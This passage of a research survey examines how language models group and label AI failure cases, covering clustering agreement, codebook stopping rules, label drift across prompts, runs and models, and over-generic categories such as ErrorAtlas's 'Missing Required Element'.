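In the pizza-ordering dataset, GPT-4o merged two of the annotator's groups, "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables", into "Entity Mislabeling". Many people would find such a merger reasonable, but it can cut the index by about half, as an invented example with ten cases shows. The person makes groups of 4, 3 and 3, and the model combines the first two, giving groups of 7 and 3. The person's grouping has 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 pairs together, and the model's has 21 + 3 = 24. All 12 of the person's pairs are also together in the model's grouping, so S is 12. There are 45 possible pairs, so E is 12 × 24 / 45 = 6.4, and M is 18. The index is (12 − 6.4) / (18 − 6.4), or about 0.48, compared with 1 for identical groupings.

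The scores on real cases were far lower than that:

| Method | Real cases | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one case at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, all cases in one prompt | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one case at a time | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all cases in one prompt | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one case at a time | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, all cases in one prompt | 0.07 | 0.01 |
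| Agglomerative clustering of embeddings | 0.05 | 0.49 |

For the synthetic cases, Chirkova and colleagues chose a list of issues and had GPT-4o reword each one many times. The high scores show that models can recognise paraphrases of the same problem. They also show that going case by case works on long lists, which is its main advantage. With a single prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 1 to 0.05 when the number of synthetic cases rose from 100 to 1,000.

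Real failures are harder to group, partly because the explanations may be wrong. But wrong explanations can't account for all of the disagreement between GPT-4o's groupings and the annotator's. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's explanations matched the annotator's in 88% of cases, according to a judge model, yet the index for the groupings was only 0.04, a rough estimate from just 17 cases. On semantic parsing, the task with the pizza orders, the figures were 94% and 0.41.

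Chirkova and colleagues attribute part of the gap to grouping being subjective, and two people would probably not have matched perfectly either. Even so, an index of 0.14 means that a model's counts can differ a lot from those of a person who has read the same failures. The test sample also underrepresented common issues, because annotators could include at most eight cases of the same issue per dataset. Its counts are therefore a poor guide to how common each issue was in the original data.

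Clustering embeddings alone did worst on real cases, even though Chirkova and colleagues told most of the clustering algorithms how many groups the annotator had used. The result suggests that similar wording doesn't reliably indicate a similar cause. It doesn't establish how well Li and colleagues' method works, because they used a newer embedding model and had GPT-5.2 consolidate the groups afterwards.

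### Deciding when the list is complete

AutoTraceGT, Lu and colleagues' pipeline for agent logs, keeps a codebook that a model can revise after each round of 30 logs, and it stops when new logs add little to the codebook. In each round, one model groups the new labels into categories and sets aside any that don't fit yet. A second model, the codebook manager, compares each new category with the existing codebook. It can add the category, merge it into an existing one, split a category or flag a problem, and it records a reason for each action. Lu and colleagues tell it to merge whenever it finds a compatible category.

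The pipeline stops when additions stay below a threshold, ε, for two rounds in a row. If aₜ stands for the additions in round t, the rule is:

aₜ < ε and aₜ₋₁ < ε

Lu and colleagues define aₜ in the main text as the number of categories added, but in their reported settings as the share of the manager's actions that are additions, with ε at 0.2. Using the share, the run can stop while almost one action in five still adds a category, whereas a count would have to fall to zero to meet the same threshold.

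Most runs ended well below the threshold of 0.2. Across 12 runs on logs from SWE-agent, a programming agent, the median share in the last round was 0.056 and the highest was 0.167. Lu and colleagues chose 0.2 because it was the smallest threshold at which all their datasets finished within a reasonable computing budget. When they lowered it to 0.1, GPT-4.1 mini needed seven more rounds on average, or about 210 more logs. The stopping point therefore depends on the computing budget as well as the data, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not identical to saturation in the methodological sense.

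The rule can also stop a run before rare failures turn up. One complete codebook for customer-service tasks took three rounds, or about 90 of the 1,980 logs. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of logs has roughly a 40% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 90 (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Its absence would not delay the stop, because the manager can't add a category for a behaviour that isn't in the sample.

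Lu and colleagues used the SWE-agent logs and GPT-5 mini to test whether the instruction to merge first causes the saturation, since a manager told to prefer merging would make few additions whatever the logs contain. They rewrote the prompt so that adding and merging needed equal justification, and turned off early stopping. The mean share of additions hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.129, and the run still met the stopping rule, so the instruction doesn't seem to create the saturation, at least in this one test. But the codebook grew from 20 categories to 26, which suggests that how finely it divides the failures, and so the number of categories reported, depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

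The manager's log shows such choices. In one run, the manager added a category called "edit application errors" with 9 supporting labels. Over the next nine versions of the codebook, it extended the definition twice and merged ten proposals into the category, including "misapplied edits", "fragile edit outcomes" and "syntax-breaking edits". By then the category had 84 supporting labels. A person who thinks editing the wrong file and breaking the syntax need different remedies can find the merger in the log and reverse it. The other three methods keep no comparable record of each merger and the reason for it.

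Those 84 labels don't measure prevalence either, since one log can supply several of them and the pipeline coded only enough logs to finish the codebook. Lu and colleagues later had a model recheck the logs and mark whether each category was present, but they used the results to study which behaviours were associated with success or failure. Teams that build a codebook from a sample need a similar second pass before they report percentages for the full set.

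### What the counts measure

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) separate four things that error analyses often mix up: observed failures, the categories researchers choose for them, the underlying failure modes, and the interventions that could fix them. Researchers can't observe the failure modes directly, so they use their categories as a stand-in. Arbuzov and colleagues call this stand-in noisy because the categories depend on how finely researchers divide the failures. They treat the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas as stand-ins of this kind.

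gpt-oss-120b created the category "Missing Required Element" and put 15.6% of the sampled failures in it, but this doesn't establish that those failures share an underlying cause. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues illustrate the category with two examples that seem to be different failure modes. On the cubes problem, Gemini worked out the missing solutions but did not report them. On the question about Tasmar, GPT-4o left out inactive ingredients that the user had not clearly asked for.

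A category can combine opposite faults. Li and colleagues define score aggregation failure to include both letting one misjudged step override an otherwise correct chain of reasoning and letting good steps hide a fatal error. Making the total score less sensitive to single steps would help in the first case but hurt in the second, so a developer can't tell from the category's prevalence which way to adjust the scoring.

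A single fix can also reduce errors in several categories. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python code can reduce errors in arithmetic, unit conversion and counting. ErrorAtlas has a category for each, with 8.5%, 1.8% and 4.7% of failures respectively. Together they account for almost 15%, nearly as much as the largest category. A team that started with the largest category could overlook this fix, although running code would not prevent every error in the three categories.

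The number of categories needs the same caution as their shares. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that, within one area of use, the number of known failure modes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures examined. They base their estimate of the rate partly on ErrorAtlas and other published lists, which mostly have between 8 and 20 categories. But ErrorMap's prompts allow no more than 25 categories at each level, so ErrorAtlas would have had a short list however many failure modes there were. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that these totals don't show how a list grows, and that someone still needs to count the failure modes in samples of increasing size from a single area. That test would need a merging method with no fixed limit on the number of categories.

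## Why labels change between cases, runs and models

A model often labels the same failures differently a second time, which can also change a category's count. Label drift is a change in the wording or meaning of labels when the failures have not changed. A model may use different words for the same cause, or a category's meaning may shift as the coder reads more cases. Labels can also change when a team rewrites the prompt, reruns it or switches models.

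### Different words for one cause

Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *LabelMate*, had three small open models, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, write their own labels for 13,210 issue reports from 30 popular software projects. Issue reports are the bug reports and feature requests that users file. Together the models produced 14,960 different labels, 63% of which appeared on only one report. The team had already removed differences in capital letters, hyphens and underscores, but the labels still included pairs such as "ui" and "user interface", or "enhancement" and "improvement".

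The likely cause is that the model labels each report in a separate call and can't see the labels it has already used. A person who had labeled one report "user interface" would probably remember that label when reading later ones. Johnston and colleagues also left examples of good labels out of the prompt to avoid narrowing the models' choices, so the models could pick any of several names. Some of the single-use labels were details too narrow to come up again, rather than synonyms. One example is "go111module", a setting in the Go programming language.

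To find synonyms, the team dropped every label that only one model had used on only one report. They grouped the remaining 6,172 labels by similarity into 529 clusters, at least half of which held eight or more. That suggests much duplication, although the clusters don't contain only synonyms. One held "enhancement", "improvement", "suggestion" and "proposal", and some developers would want to distinguish proposals from improvements.

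In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model and several human annotators each wrote up to three labels for every segment of text. The model produced fewer different labels than the people did, even though it worked in separate calls and lacked what the study calls "cumulative coding awareness".

Synonyms matter because they split a cause's count. In this invented example, a developer has 100 failed answers from a travel assistant:

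| Cause | Labels the model wrote | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the date in the request | "ignores travel date" (16), "missing time constraint" (14), "wrong day assumed" (12) | 42 |
| Gets the sums wrong | "arithmetic error" (27), "price miscalculated" (3) | 30 |
| Returns data that other programs can't read | "invalid JSON" (28) | 28 |

Among the raw labels, "invalid JSON" ranks first with 28 cases and "arithmetic error" second with 27, while no label about dates has more than 16. After merging, the date problem ranks first with 42 cases and the JSON problem ranks last, so a developer who worked from the raw list would start with the smallest problem.

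Synonyms probably affect the counts of some causes more than others. Most calls will label malformed JSON (a standard data format) "invalid JSON", because that is the usual name for the fault. Calls can describe a misread request in many ways, which splits its count across several labels. Raw counts therefore tend to overstate familiar technical faults relative to failures with no established name.

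### Categories whose meaning shifts during reading

People change their definitions as they read, even when no model does the labelling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for model outputs. The participants graded answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Two participants started with a rule that every item must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it", had to rethink the rule about hashtags after noticing that some answers contained "#Nike" and others "Nike".

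Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted an existing criterion, and the same five wanted to add new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. This happens because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Their criteria might have settled with more time, though Shankar and colleagues doubted it because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and a system in use keeps producing new outputs. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a person's labels can be consistent even when their judgment has changed.

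The idea is still current. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of criteria for grading model outputs, names EvalGen as its closest precedent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how much people's judgements of the same material change in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation for overall quality was 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first rating exactly. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be due to chance, so most of the change came from individuals moving in different directions. The relative importance that the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable, which suggests that their standards changed less than their ratings of a single idea.

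These participants were grading outputs or ideas rather than naming causes of failure, but someone who codes failures faces a similar difficulty. The label "ignores instructions" may have a narrower meaning on the tenth case than on the ninetieth, in which case its count combines two different things.

A model that keeps a running codebook can change a label's meaning in the same way. Lu and colleagues' codebook manager merged other categories into "edit application errors" but kept the name. The label first covered edits that the system rejected or that immediately broke the code, and by the fourth version it also covered speculative edits. Lu and colleagues later rechecked the logs with the finished codebook, which applied one definition to all of them.

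### A new prompt or a second run

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested how much ErrorMap's labels depend on the wording of the prompt. They ran the step that diagnoses and labels each failure with the original prompt and two other versions. They then used a small embedding model to calculate the cosine similarity between the labels from those two versions and the original labels. The mean was 53%, or 0.53, which is the average score across pairs of labels, not the share of labels that matched.

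The team also read 100 pairs by hand. In 45% of them, both labels expressed the same idea, but one covered only part of the other. In another 30%, the labels were compatible but differed in how specific they were. In the remaining 25%, the labels named different errors.

A good merging step could put the first 75 pairs into matching categories, so that only the 25 pairs describing different errors could affect the counts. If the 100 pairs were a random sample, the true share of such pairs is probably between 17% and 33%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues don't report rerunning an unchanged prompt, so some of these differences might have appeared without any rewording.

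Labels may change because one mistake can have several fair descriptions. For example, a model may wrongly state that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. An analyst could call this a factual error or a confusion about what different molecules do. Both labels are reasonable, so a small change in the prompt could switch the label from one to the other.

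Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how often a failure fits more than one description. Twelve models gave 1,546 wrong answers to maths problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 checked each wrong answer for evidence of each type of failure separately, and found evidence of more than one type in 50.1% of the answers. Beesetty's program had to choose a single category, so it checked the categories in a fixed order and took the first match.

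The program tested first for "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. Beesetty then had the program test first for "reasoning drift", in which an answer starts correctly and goes wrong at a later step. Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve. Across all six possible orders, collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, although Claude's evidence was the same each time.

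These categories were fixed, but in open coding the model makes a similar choice whenever the prompt asks for one cause. This choice is harder to notice because the model makes it while writing the diagnosis, and nobody can rerun the same evidence in a different order.

Beesetty also changed the prompt to use the instructions that native speakers had received for the same task, with a narrower definition of collapse, an example and a yes-or-no question. On 106 cases, Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from a kappa of 0.147 to 0.636. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the prompt, but the test doesn't separate the effects of the definition, the example and the question.

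Labels can change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) covers ten runs of each combination of model and prompt on material from software communities. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468 across runs. Kappa varied less for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Labels can still change when kappa is steady, because two runs can be equally accurate but wrong about different cases.

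### A different model

Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, separated the effect of rerunning a model from the effect of changing models. They split 668 workplace interviews into 13,166 short passages and had each of eight models code every passage three times, using a shared codebook that Claude Opus 4.8 had written. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more than two coders. Their version also gives partial credit when two coders choose overlapping sets of codes.

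Three runs of the same model agreed with each other at 0.78 to 0.91 on average, depending on the model. Different models given the same categories and definitions agreed at only 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the topic of the interviews. Changing the model therefore altered the labels more than running it again. Differences in the models' settings may explain part of the gap. In a small test on 60 passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement between runs rose from 0.760 to 0.815 when the team reduced how much it could reason before answering.

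The models also differed in the categories they wrote themselves. For each of six topics, Tamme and colleagues gave all eight models the same 15 interviews and the same instructions. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 categories per codebook and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. For workload, Opus had separate categories for working hours, time to recover and stress, while GPT-4.1 had one for interruptions and switching between tasks. The choice of model would therefore affect whether an analyst could report how many employees talked about their hours or how many talked about interruptions. Each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of this difference may be chance.

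Codebooks vary for failures as well as for interviews. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to produce a codebook of 20 categories from the SWE-agent logs, while runs with Gemini 3 Flash on the same logs ended with a median of 11.

Johnston and colleagues saw the same effect in open labels. Together, their three models produced an average of 8.14 different labels per report, and only 2.49 of these came from more than one model. These figures exaggerate the disagreement because labels only matched if their wording was identical, so "ui" and "user interface" would count as different labels. Llama gave almost five labels per report, while Gemma and Qwen each gave fewer than three. Models can also make the same errors, so even perfect agreement between them would not mean the labels were correct.

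A team can change models without meaning to. Companies often offer a model under a general name that points to whichever version is current, and most of the names that Tamme and colleagues recorded were of this kind. If a team counts its failures in January and again in June, and the company updates the model in between, a rise in one category might come from how the new version labels cases rather than from a change in the product. The team can avoid this by using the same dated version for both counts or by relabelling the January cases with the June model.

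### Why categories can be stable when labels are not

Lists of categories change less than the labels on single cases. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt ErrorAtlas twice and matched the new categories to the original 17 by hand. For the first rebuild, they rephrased the prompt and drew a new sample of 15% of the failures instead of 10%. In that rebuild, 88% of the new categories matched an original one (precision), and 15 of the 17 original categories, also 88%, appeared again (recall). The two missing categories contained less than 2% of the failures.

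For the second rebuild, they used a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, and a sample of only 5%. Every category the smaller model found was on the original list, so precision was 100%. But it missed eight of the 17 categories, including factual errors and irrelevant content, and recall fell to 52%. Those eight contained about 27% of the failures in the original ErrorAtlas. Because the team changed the model and the sample size together, it's unclear which change lowered recall.

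The team matched some categories generously, pairing "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error", and "Counting/Enumeration Error" with "Statistical or Probability Miscalculation". Without these two pairs, the recall of the first rebuild would be 13 of 17, or 76%. The team also compared the categories but not their shares, so a rebuilt ErrorAtlas might still rank the failures differently.

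Lu and colleagues tested how stable whole codebooks were with AutoTraceGT. They combined three datasets with four models and ran each of the 12 combinations three times, on different logs each time. They also tested the wording of the open-coding prompt on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. One new version reordered and rephrased the instructions and replaced the examples, and another was much shorter. They ran the original and both new versions with the logs in two orders.

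| Codebooks compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same dataset and model, different logs | 0.923 (mean) |
| Different dataset, different model or both | 0.791 (median) |
| ALFWorld, different prompts | 0.932 (mean) |
| ALFWorld, same prompt, logs in a different order | 0.929 (mean) |
| Different datasets, as a baseline for the ALFWorld test | 0.777 (mean) |

Codebooks from reruns were clearly more similar to each other than the baseline pairs were. All 12 combinations had an average similarity above 0.901, which only 5% of the baseline pairs exceeded. The baseline is stricter than it looks, because 162 of its 594 pairs describe the same dataset with different models. Rewording the prompt made no more difference than changing the order of the logs.

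A list of categories can stay the same even when individual labels change. Merging labels removes many differences in wording and specificity. Such differences accounted for 75 of the 100 pairs that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues read. A common category will also appear on the list if only some of its cases get the right label. If 40 failures share a cause and a rerun mislabels ten of them, the other 30 will still produce the category.

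Category counts can stay the same when individual labels change, if the changes cancel out. Suppose a model labels 60 failures "misread question" and 40 "calculation error". On a second run, it moves 12 cases from the first category to the second and 12 the other way. The totals are still 60 and 40, although 24 of the 100 cases have a different label. If the model instead moves 15 cases from the first category to the second and 3 the other way, the totals become 48 and 52. Only 18 labels have changed, but "calculation error" is now the more common category.

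Random variation between runs is more likely to cancel out across cases than the effect of a new prompt or model, which tends to shift the labels on many cases in the same direction, as Beesetty's change of order did. A developer can therefore trust the list of common categories more than their ranking, and the ranking more than the label on any single case.

The method of building the list also affects how much the results vary between runs. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), a tool called CLIMB gave more stable results over five runs than the comparison method. CLIMB groups items by their embeddings, so it makes fewer calls to a language model and has fewer chances to vary.

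### Where cosine similarity misleads

Much of the evidence on stability relies on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors a and b point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. But an embedding model is trained on ordinary text, not on which differences matter to someone fixing a system.

The score can be low even when two labels name the same error. In the prompt test, "missing temporal specification for midnight setting" and "missing explicit time reference" scored only 0.21, although Ashury-Tahan and colleagues judged that the labels differed in specificity and did not contradict each other. Johnston and colleagues had a similar problem when they clustered their labels, because no single setting kept equivalent labels together and different ones apart. A stricter setting separated "docs" from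 "documentation" and "segfault" from "segmentation fault", while a looser one grouped "regression", "quantization" and "image processing". They describe the setting as a maximum distance, but the number of clusters rises with it, so it works like a minimum similarity.

A high score can also hide an important difference. ErrorAtlas has one category, "False Positive Detection", for models that report an error where there is none, and another, "Error Detection Failure", for models that miss a real one. The two share a topic and much of their wording, so an embedding model may well place them close together. But making a model more cautious about reporting errors would reduce the first fault and worsen the second.

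Similarity scores for whole codebooks can be even harder to interpret. For the ALFWorld test, Lu and colleagues reduced each codebook to one average vector, called a centroid, and compared the centroids. A centroid reflects what a codebook is about but not how finely it divides the failures. The SWE-agent codebooks with and without the merge-first instruction had different numbers of categories, yet their similarity was 0.957, which is higher than the average for reruns. A developer would still get a different list of problems and different counts from each.

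A similarity score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed one interview six times, and the similarity between runs was mostly 0.78 to 0.91. The baseline pairs in Lu and colleagues' study had a median similarity of 0.791, near the bottom of that range. The two studies are not directly comparable because different embedding models produce different scales, so a reader would need to know how unrelated themes score on the scale used for the Gemini runs.

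Lu and colleagues measured a baseline, so their scores can be corrected much as kappa corrects for chance agreement. Their reruns had a median similarity of 0.929, about two-thirds of the way from the baseline of 0.791 to a perfect 1. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give no baseline for single labels, so their mean of 53% could reflect strong or weak agreement. Their hand review is more informative because it shows how many of the differences were only in wording.

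## Why labels come out too general

A label is over-generic when it fits so many failures that a reader learns little about any of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, sorted 705 failures reported by users of the open models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. One kind of crash happens when a model is set up to handle texts too long for its KV cache, the memory that holds its intermediate results. The study's taxonomy places this crash at three levels:

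| Label | Failures covered | Share of all 705 | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime crash | 431 | 61.1% | Read the log to find out what happened |
| Memory issue | 79 | 11.2% | Check memory use, without knowing which part ran out |
| KV cache allocation error | 7 | 1.0% | Lower the maximum text length or enlarge the cache |

All three labels are correct, but "runtime crash" also covers failed installations and invalid settings, which have nothing to do with memory. Only the third label points to a fix. Adding the model and the length of the text would make that label narrower without changing the fix.

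### Where the generality comes from

A model can often write plausible labels from what it already knows about a subject. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 guessed the topics of two document collections without seeing any documents. For summaries of bills in the US Congress, over 95% of its guesses were on the human-made list of topics, but for science-fiction stories, none were. The study also ran TopicGPT, which has a model read documents and name their topics, on both collections. It found 73 topics in the bills, but only "Science and Technology" and three subtopics in the stories, which another model had written around 16 themes.

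These labels were document topics, but a model labeling failures can also write "reasoning error" or "misunderstood the task" without reading the log closely. The number of topics also depends on the model. With the same procedure, GPT-4 found four topics in the stories, LLaMA-2-70B found 21, and Mistral-7B found 33, although the LLaMA and Mistral groupings matched the real themes slightly less well than GPT-4's.

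Models may be especially likely to give new kinds of failure generic labels. Yu and colleagues labelled their cases by hand partly because they feared that a model would force unfamiliar failures into generic categories. Their example is a fault in code that calculates with 8-bit numbers, which may be too recent to appear in a model's training data. They didn't test this concern by having a model label the failures. The science-fiction result is consistent with their concern, but an error message often includes the name of the fault, and a model could avoid a generic label by reusing that wording.

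Merging can also broaden a category that started out specific, as happened to "edit application errors" in Lu and colleagues' codebook. The category's growth from 9 labels to 84 is not strong evidence of broadening, because the pipeline was also reading more logs. If each of the ten versions followed one round of 30 logs, the category gained about eight labels per round, slightly fewer than the nine it started with.

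The codebook manager's reasons for merging proposals are better evidence. After extending the category's definition a second time, the manager merged seven more proposals into it without changing the definition again, usually on the grounds that the category already covered them. Each extension made later mergers easier to justify. Some proposals were duplicates, such as "misapplied edits", which came up three times under almost the same name. But the wider category mixes failures that need different fixes. A syntax check would catch an edit that breaks the code, but not a valid edit based on a wrong guess.

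Sometimes researchers ask for general names in the prompt. ErrorMap's prompt for building categories includes an instruction to rename "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge" as "Factual Error", because the issue is factual accuracy, "not biology specifically". General names suit ErrorAtlas, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues designed for comparing models across fields, because a factual error can occur in a programming benchmark, where an anatomy error would not.

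The team could recover some of the lost detail by counting errors separately for each subject. On the question set MMLU-Pro, factual errors were unusually common in health, even more so than in history. Someone building a medical assistant would also want to know whether the errors concerned anatomy or drug doses, and would have to go back to the individual labels to find out.

ErrorMap's limit of 25 top-level categories has a similar effect. With 7,049 failures, each category must hold at least 282 on average. The prompt for single cases warns against ambiguous titles, but it suggests replacing "Wrong multiple choice selection" with "Misinterpretation of concept", which could describe almost any mistake on a science question.

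### The largest category in ErrorAtlas

The label "Missing Required Element" in ErrorAtlas seems too general because its subcategories cover failures that probably need different fixes. One subcategory is for answers that fail to repeat the prompt exactly, and another is for answers that lack context. A third, for missing output, includes both empty answers and failures to match a result to one of the answer choices. This last kind of failure also overlaps with "Answer Selection Error", a separate top-level category. "Missing Required Element" covers 15.56% of the failures and appears in 31 of the 35 datasets and 82 of the 83 models, but this spread doesn't prove that the label is too general, since a category with about 1,100 cases would turn up in many places anyway.

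Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models often leave out required details and that researchers have paid too little attention to this. They read cases by hand and found answers that skipped part of the question or ignored a constraint, so the weakness is real. But whether it ranks first depends on how broadly the analyst model defined the category. If the model had split that category in half, "Specification Misinterpretation" would have ranked first with 11.5%.

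People also write labels that are too general. In a human taxonomy of failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the label "inefficient plan" covered several kinds of wasted effort. Lu and colleagues' pipeline identified one of these, where the agent switches rapidly between turning pages and restarting its search without using what it has seen. They call this "mode oscillation without synthesis" and argue that it needs a different remedy from other inefficient plans. The MMLU-Pro paper's manual analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes put 39% of them under "reasoning errors".

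Models may produce broader labels than people do on the same material. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a trained researcher wrote 65 detailed labels under 7 headings, while the models wrote 22 under 10 headings. Nearly all of the models' labels had a counterpart among the researcher's. The study had only one human coder, so the difference could partly reflect that person's preference for fine distinctions.

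### Measuring how general a label is

One simple measure is the information that a label carries, in bits. If p is the share of failures with the label, then:

I = −log₂ p

A label that fits half of the failures carries 1 bit of information, and one that fits 95% carries only 0.07 bits. In the crash example, "runtime crash" carries 0.7 bits, "memory issue" 3.2 and "KV cache allocation error" 6.7.

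This measure depends only on the label's share of failures, not on its meaning. "Missing Required Element" carries 2.7 bits, but that number doesn't show how varied its cases are. A precise label such as "invalid JSON" carries only 1 bit if half of all failures have that cause, even though a developer would know exactly what to fix. Labels used only once score highest, even if they are useless, so the measure works best as a warning about very common labels.

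It also helps to check whether a label separates systems, tasks or outcomes. In Lu and colleagues' web-browsing runs, clicks in general were associated with success, but clicks followed by closing the task without checking it were associated with failure. A single label for clicking would have hidden this difference.

But a general label can pass this check. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the best and worst models in each of five error categories on MMLU-Pro, the difference was most statistically significant for "Incomplete Answer". That category is useful for choosing between models, but a developer still wouldn't know why the answers were incomplete.

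A third test is to give a reader the label and several failures and ask which one it came from. Suppose there are n failures, the other failures are drawn at random, and the reader recognises every case that fits the label and guesses among them. The expected share of correct choices is:

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

A reader choosing among five failures would be right 98% of the time for a label that fits 1% of cases, 39% for one that fits half, and 21% for one that fits 95%, compared with 20% for random guessing. For "Missing Required Element", the reader would be right 73% of the time. The test is harder and more informative if all five failures come from the same category, because the reader then has to rely on any detail the label adds beyond the category.

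Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran a test in the opposite direction. They showed a judge model one failure and had it choose between the assigned category and a random one. The judge chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This is evidence about accuracy, but a broad category can score well on this test because a random alternative like "Unit Conversion Error" is usually easy to rule out.

Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues measured usefulness more directly by having 120 people answer questions about the bills or the stories before and after using one of four tools. Annotators then compared the answers in pairs. People who used TopicGPT gave better answers about the bills than those who used an older method that lists keywords, but TopicGPT ranked lower on the stories than on the bills because its topics for the stories were generic. Embedding-based scores showed few significant differences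 between the tools, so a team that relied on them could have missed the problem.

### What might make labels more specific

**Banning generic labels.** The simplest remedy is to ban generic labels in the prompt, as Li, Chen and colleagues did in their evaluator study, but there is little evidence of how well this works. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) comes closest to a test. Its prompt for coding interviews went through eight versions, and early ones produced overly broad codes. In the final version, the model had to check its codes against a rubric that required "narrow and distinct meanings", but it also had to provide quotations, explanations and line numbers, so any of these changes could have caused the improvement. None of these studies ran the same prompt with and without the ban.

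Banning particular words, as ErrorMap's prompts do, doesn't stop a model from creating a broad category with a more specific name. Requiring more detail can also lead the model to invent a cause that the log doesn't support.

Layered categories let an analyst count failures at a broad level and look for fixes at a narrow one, provided that each layer adds information. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe an answer that failed to explain how John of Brienne, a medieval nobleman, became King of Jerusalem. It left out his marriage to Queen Maria and the regency that followed, and offered vague inspirational statements instead. ErrorMap filed it under "Missing Required Element", then "Missing Contextual Details", then "Background Context Omission", with the label "Missing Historical Basis". All four names indicate that something is missing, and only the last refers to history. None refers to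 the inspirational statements, which may be the best clue to what the model was doing wrong.

The layers in the taxonomy by Yu and colleagues are more useful, as the crash example shows. It has 60 detailed categories of symptoms and causes. The team practised on 50 cases before labelling the full set, and pairs of annotators working independently reached a kappa above 0.92. Detailed labels can therefore be consistent, at least when people write precise definitions and practise together first.

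Attaching a quotation to a label lets the reader recover details the label leaves out, but it doesn't make the label more specific. In an example from *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, an employee was asked how their company promotes diversity and replied, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labeled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and the other labeled it "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". Both attached the same quotation. The first label names only the topic, so it would also fit an employee with the opposite view.

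Lu and colleagues compared their pipeline, which reads logs in rounds, with a single prompt containing as many logs as would fit. On three benchmarks, the single prompt produced 10, 12 and 10 categories, while the pipeline produced 20, 17 and 13. The pipeline also read more logs, so the extra categories may come from behaviours that were missing from the single prompt's logs, as well as from finer distinctions.

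The best answers in the study by Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues came from people using BASS, a tool in which a model suggests topics and the user accepts or changes them. Users accepted 93% of the suggestions for the bills but only 62% for the stories. Revision therefore seems most worthwhile on unfamiliar material, although some users found the work demanding and weren't sure when to stop.

### A narrow rule for "other"

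Many codebooks have a fallback category for cases that fit nowhere else. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, studied two such categories, using codebooks from political science. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. The codebook defined "Other" mainly by what it excluded, as incidents that were "not easily categorized". Of the reports that belonged in "Other", Llama put only 42% there and 30% under assassination. It also put some riots under "Other".

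Tai and Li rewrote the rule to say when "Other" does apply, either because the report gives too little information about the attacker and target or because the event fits none of the other types. They then limited assassination to cases where the attacker had singled out the victim. They measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a category's cases the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. On 1,045 new reports, F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "Other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for riots, even though they hadn't changed the riots entry.

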